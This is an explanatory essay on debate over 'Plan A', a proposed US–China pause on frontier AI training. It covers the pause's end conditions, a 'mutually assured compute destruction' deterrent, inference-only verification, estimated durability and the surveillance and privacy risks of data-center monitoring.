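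To end the pause, the parties would have to agree that they knew enough about safety to resume training. If training stays forbidden until both governments consent, either can prolong the pause indefinitely, but if the pause expires unless both renew it, either can end it by waiting. The government that expects to do better in a race will prefer an expiry date, so negotiators would need to choose between these rules before the pause starts, when neither side knows exactly who will benefit.

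### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's main deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction", or MACD. Each country gives the other the means to disable its AI chips, on the understanding that whichever country uses this power will lose its own chips in return.

The idea resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed as an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence. In their version, rivals respond to a state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. That requires no agreement, but rivals have to find a way to carry out the sabotage, whereas under MACD each country deliberately makes itself vulnerable.

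Plan A's deterrent combines the location of data centers with software on the chips. In Forethought's description, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could reach them, and American chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China. Astral Codex Ten says the chips would "eventually" have software that lets either country halt their work, so the deterrent might not be ready for the pause in 2029. In the first year, the most likely penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed training. If China really was behind, it would have more to fear from that than the United States would.

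MACD is meant to deter the sudden breakout that Davidson fears once the world has built far more chips. Forethought points out that how much the extra chips matter depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the stock of chips could make a manageable danger severe.

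The critic of Plan A doubts that the deterrent would work as it does for nuclear weapons. Radar can detect missiles, and each side knows the other can detect them. There is no such clear signal that an AI project has become dangerous, so leaders would depend on experts who are known for disagreeing. A government might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might do so if it thought its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, and it might fear that an unstable American president would do so on impulse.

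Inference-only verification could partly supply the missing signal. An undeclared cable between racks, or thousands of responses that no permitted model could have produced, would be much clearer evidence than expert opinion. This is probably the best argument for combining the two. But the signal is clear only while all new training is forbidden, and MACD becomes most important later, when some training is legal again. The "continue" messages might be more useful as a milder penalty. A country could withhold them from one data center for a week, which would be a costly but reversible response, between a complaint and the loss of everything.

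### How long would it last?

Plan A's writers do not expect the deal to be especially durable. According to Friedman, they estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be

$$1 - 0.52^{1/10} \approx 6.3\%$$

a year, and the chance of getting from 2029 to 2040 without serious trouble would be slightly under half. A pause of one year would have about a 94 percent chance. The risk is surely not constant, though. It may be highest at the start, before the equipment works and the governments have any experience with each other, or near the end, when the prize for cheating is greatest.

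In the failure scenarios, the monitoring mostly works, but people fail to act on what it shows. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee. Officials approve systems because they want the project to succeed. A leader decides it is time to move ahead openly and dares the others to stop him. More accurate taps and faster replay would not help much in any of these cases, though they would remove the excuse that nobody knew, which might matter to a government looking for a reason not to respond.

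### Would the checks become a system of surveillance?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A could let governments monitor ordinary users. If taps can read unencrypted traffic in every large data center, governments can easily read what people ask AI. Plan A predicts that nearly the whole economy will run on AI by then, so these requests could include business plans, political strategy and private conversations. Plan A also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines.

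Plan A provides for some "zero data retention", meaning that the operator keeps no record of what users write, but the critic considers this protection thin. By his account, the plan allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run with full zero retention, 100 million with a probabilistic version, and 100 billion with none. If all three categories were full, about one chip in a million would run with full zero retention. The plan also has elaborate mechanisms to stop countries from leaving the deal, but none to stop them from abolishing the privacy rules.

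Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the rules apply to a small industry and would hardly affect anyone else. An H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody has one in a phone or a laptop. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could organize that in secret. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to cap it or have the chips redesigned, but people still wouldn't need licenses. He accepts that the ban on new open-weight models does reduce freedom, although nobody would track down the existing ones.

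This addresses the fear that governments would control everyone's computers, but not the fear that they would read everyone's prompts. A Plan A author replied to the critic more directly on this second fear, saying he thinks surveillance would be even worse without the deal because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the open-weights ban and with much wider use of zero data retention.

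How much privacy users lose also depends on which checks the parties choose. Enforcing a limit on data transfer requires measuring only the amount of traffic. Replay requires the operator to keep prompts and responses, perhaps for months, and the user's own police or intelligence service could seek those records. The verifier could instead choose its sample within an hour and let the operator delete the rest, which may be roughly what "probabilistic" retention means. At a sampling rate of 0.1 percent, there would still be a 63 percent chance that the operator kept at least one prompt from someone who sent 1,000. The verifier would also be unable to go back and check the deleted records.

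Another participant in the discussion argued that for every plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar one that leaves it with the governments and companies in charge, and that they would rationally choose that one. He thought only Plan S could avoid this. His argument is probably too strong, since rivals have reason to limit each other's power, but it points to a real weakness in a deal that relies on reciprocity. Each country's inspectors will enforce the limits on training because their own country's safety depends on them, but they may have little reason to protect the other country's users. The United States, for example, might not care at all if the Chinese government read its own citizens' prompts. Users would have to rely on their own country's courts, legislatures and press to protect their privacy, and in China these offer little protection against the state.
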